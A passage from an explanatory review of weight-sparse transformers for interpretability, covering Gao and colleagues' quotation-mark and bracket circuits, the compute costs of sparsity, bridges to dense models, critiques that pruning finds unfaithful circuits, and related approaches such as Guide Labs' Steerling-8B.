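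A weak model might have small circuits simply because it does little, so Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted ordinary code equally well. They pruned both the same way and found that, at any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

### Closing a string

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 units and 9 connections for matching the closing mark to the opening one.

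The first MLP block has two neurons that write to different dimensions of the residual stream. One dimension becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind, so it detects quotation marks. The other becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last position is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark, wherever it is, and copies the mark's type to the last position. A positive value there raises the score of a closing double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

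For example, if the type is +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and the opening mark gets 95% of the head's attention, the head writes about +1.9 or −1.9.

The researchers checked this account by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average, and the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. Across their tasks, ablating only the circuit's units severely damaged the otherwise intact model's performance. They also tested whether the query is constant by fixing it on all kinds of training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, about a sixth of the increase from removing the head's output. However, some units did not have a single meaning outside the task.

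The two neurons and the parts of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood this circuit by following the weights, without starting from a task. That would be close to how an engineer reads a netlist. But the team chose this circuit and two others because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

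### A circuit that predicts mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing square bracket or two. A head in layer 2 detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to that average, so the model closes two brackets only if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

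| Text | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One |
| List inside a list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |
| Long list inside a list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made both. The long lists also caused errors in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. The successful predictions are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the circuit's small size, since a wrong account would probably not have predicted such specific failures.

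But this circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main units have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

### Capability against readability

For a network of fixed size, making more of the weights zero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider improves this trade-off. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same as the network grows, its predictions improve and its circuits get smaller. A million nonzero weights average 100 per unit in a network of 10,000 units but only 10 per unit in one of 100,000, and training has more freedom to choose where the connections go in the larger network.

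More training data didn't have the same effect. It improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

It also hasn't been shown that the improvement with width continues to useful sizes. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. For comparison, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 124 million parameters.

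The most serious objection is that sparse models need far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because AI processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on these circuits but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues think that even specially designed hardware couldn't close it, because the chip would need extra space to send each weight separately to where it is used.

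The comparison with chip design is weakest here. The rules of digital design are worth their drawbacks because they make chips reliable and let people design them in parts, as well as making them readable. A company that trains a sparse model pays far more and gains only readability.

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note on the project, calls having to train a new model a "downside" that the team accepts to get clean circuits. The paper proposes a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3, whose circuits researchers could use to learn what to look for in larger models. This would work only if sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, a version of the universality that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020.

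It is also unclear whether the method would work on harder tasks. In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post that announced the paper, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complicated behaviour to produce enormous circuits that people might need AI to interpret, and they admit that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

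Even in the small models, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other jobs. The researchers suggest that much wider models might fix this, since sparse autoencoders can have millions of units and these models had only thousands. But a little superposition may be useful to a network.

The units also don't behave like digital signals. When Gao and colleagues replaced each unit's activation with one of two values, many circuits still worked, but others needed the exact amounts. The bracket circuit has to distinguish at least three levels: outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made the two-value version work better but the circuits larger, so more zeros don't make a network more readable in every respect.

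### Bridges to an ordinary model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond by adding a bridge before each attention and MLP block. A bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation by the bridges. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, where one model processes the first few blocks and the other processes the rest. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to assign one of the two models to each block, but training covers only the combinations that switch models once.

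To test the result, the researchers took a four-layer sparse model with a circuit for closing strings and changed the unit that records the type of quotation mark. They translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. Given a string that opened with a double quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single one. A similar edit made it more likely to write a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

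These edits show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in roughly the direction the bridge found, and that the model's output depends on this representation. They don't show that the dense model computes the type with two neurons or moves it with one attention head. Training matches the models only at the boundaries between blocks, so a dense block could use hundreds of neurons for a calculation that the sparse block does with two. For now, the sparse circuit is a good hypothesis about the dense model. Testing it would require finding and changing the corresponding steps inside the dense blocks.

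### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. But some of the circuits didn't match what the original model was doing.

Drori first invented a nonsense task that no text would have taught the model. Where a story called for "he" or "she", the model had to predict "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 units, but 30 is very few for a task the model never learned.

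Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first person's gender. All the examples used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the original model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender.

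Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning and says little about whether sparse training works. The circuits may also have been less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues because Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages. Drori found that using averages usually gave larger circuits, with around 100 units for the pronoun task. This criticism applies less to the predicted mistakes with long lists, because they occurred in the complete model. For other circuits, an adversary like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used could show whether the result depends on which units the search removed.

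Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by testing single weights in complete models, using the short written rules described in the previous section. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15% reliably passed in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues and about 10% in Drori's, far higher shares than in the ordinary models. Sparse training therefore seems to make weights easier to understand even when they aren't studied for a particular task, although most of the nonzero weights still failed.

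Training larger sparse models doesn't settle which circuit is right, either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple logical proofs, setting up to 90% of the weights to zero. A dense and a sparse model seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but much of the overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random.

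### Cheaper restrictions

Other researchers have looked for less demanding restrictions, and the least demanding is to remove weights after training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights in image classifiers and usually retrained them to recover accuracy. The remaining weights divided more cleanly into groups, but the circuits were no smaller. A circuit for one class of image used 15% of the original model's units, and the circuits in the main pruned models were slightly larger. Setting many weights to zero is therefore not enough to make a model's computation simpler. The timing may matter, since Gao and colleagues imposed the zeros during training, though they also removed far more weights and studied language models.

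Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replaced each of the 48 dense attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with the product of two sparse ones, then retrained the nonzero entries. The retrained model predicted text about as well as a model they had trained to be sparse, with a loss of 3.44 against 3.45, and used less than 1% as much training text. But only about 68% of the weights in that comparison model were zero, so it was much denser than the models with the cleanest circuits. The retrained model's circuits may also differ from those of the original GPT-2 small.

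Limiting how many neurons can be active at once can also make a network easier to read. In *Sparse Transformer*, each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on a token. A language model wrote descriptions of these neurons, then used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron would activate on new examples. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. But the sparse model used eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. Both models were tiny and trained only on simple children's stories.

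In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used the largest complete model of any of these groups, OLMo-7B (seven billion parameters). They retrained it to use as few attention links between tokens as possible without letting its loss rise much. The retrained model kept only 0.44% of the links. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and it did nearly as well as the original on standard tests. Across GPT-2 and OLMo, circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Having fewer connections makes it much easier to see where information goes, but the weights inside each head and MLP block are as dense as before.

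### Readable models in use

No weight-sparse model has reached practical use. Guide Labs, a company using a different approach, has come closest to a readable product. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an eight-billion-parameter language model that links each token it generates to concepts people can understand. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that both capability and readability improved as the company trained larger models of this kind. Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (June 2026) announced a platform based on Steerling-8B as an invitation-only research preview.

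The forum post *Steerling-8B*, named after the model, points out that the concepts enter the computation just before the model produces its next token. Training also rewards the model for matching labels that people recognise, so the concepts could look right without causing the output. Guide Labs can change the output by strengthening or suppressing a concept, which suggests that the concepts have some effect. But the earlier layers, which determine which concepts apply, are still an ordinary dense network.
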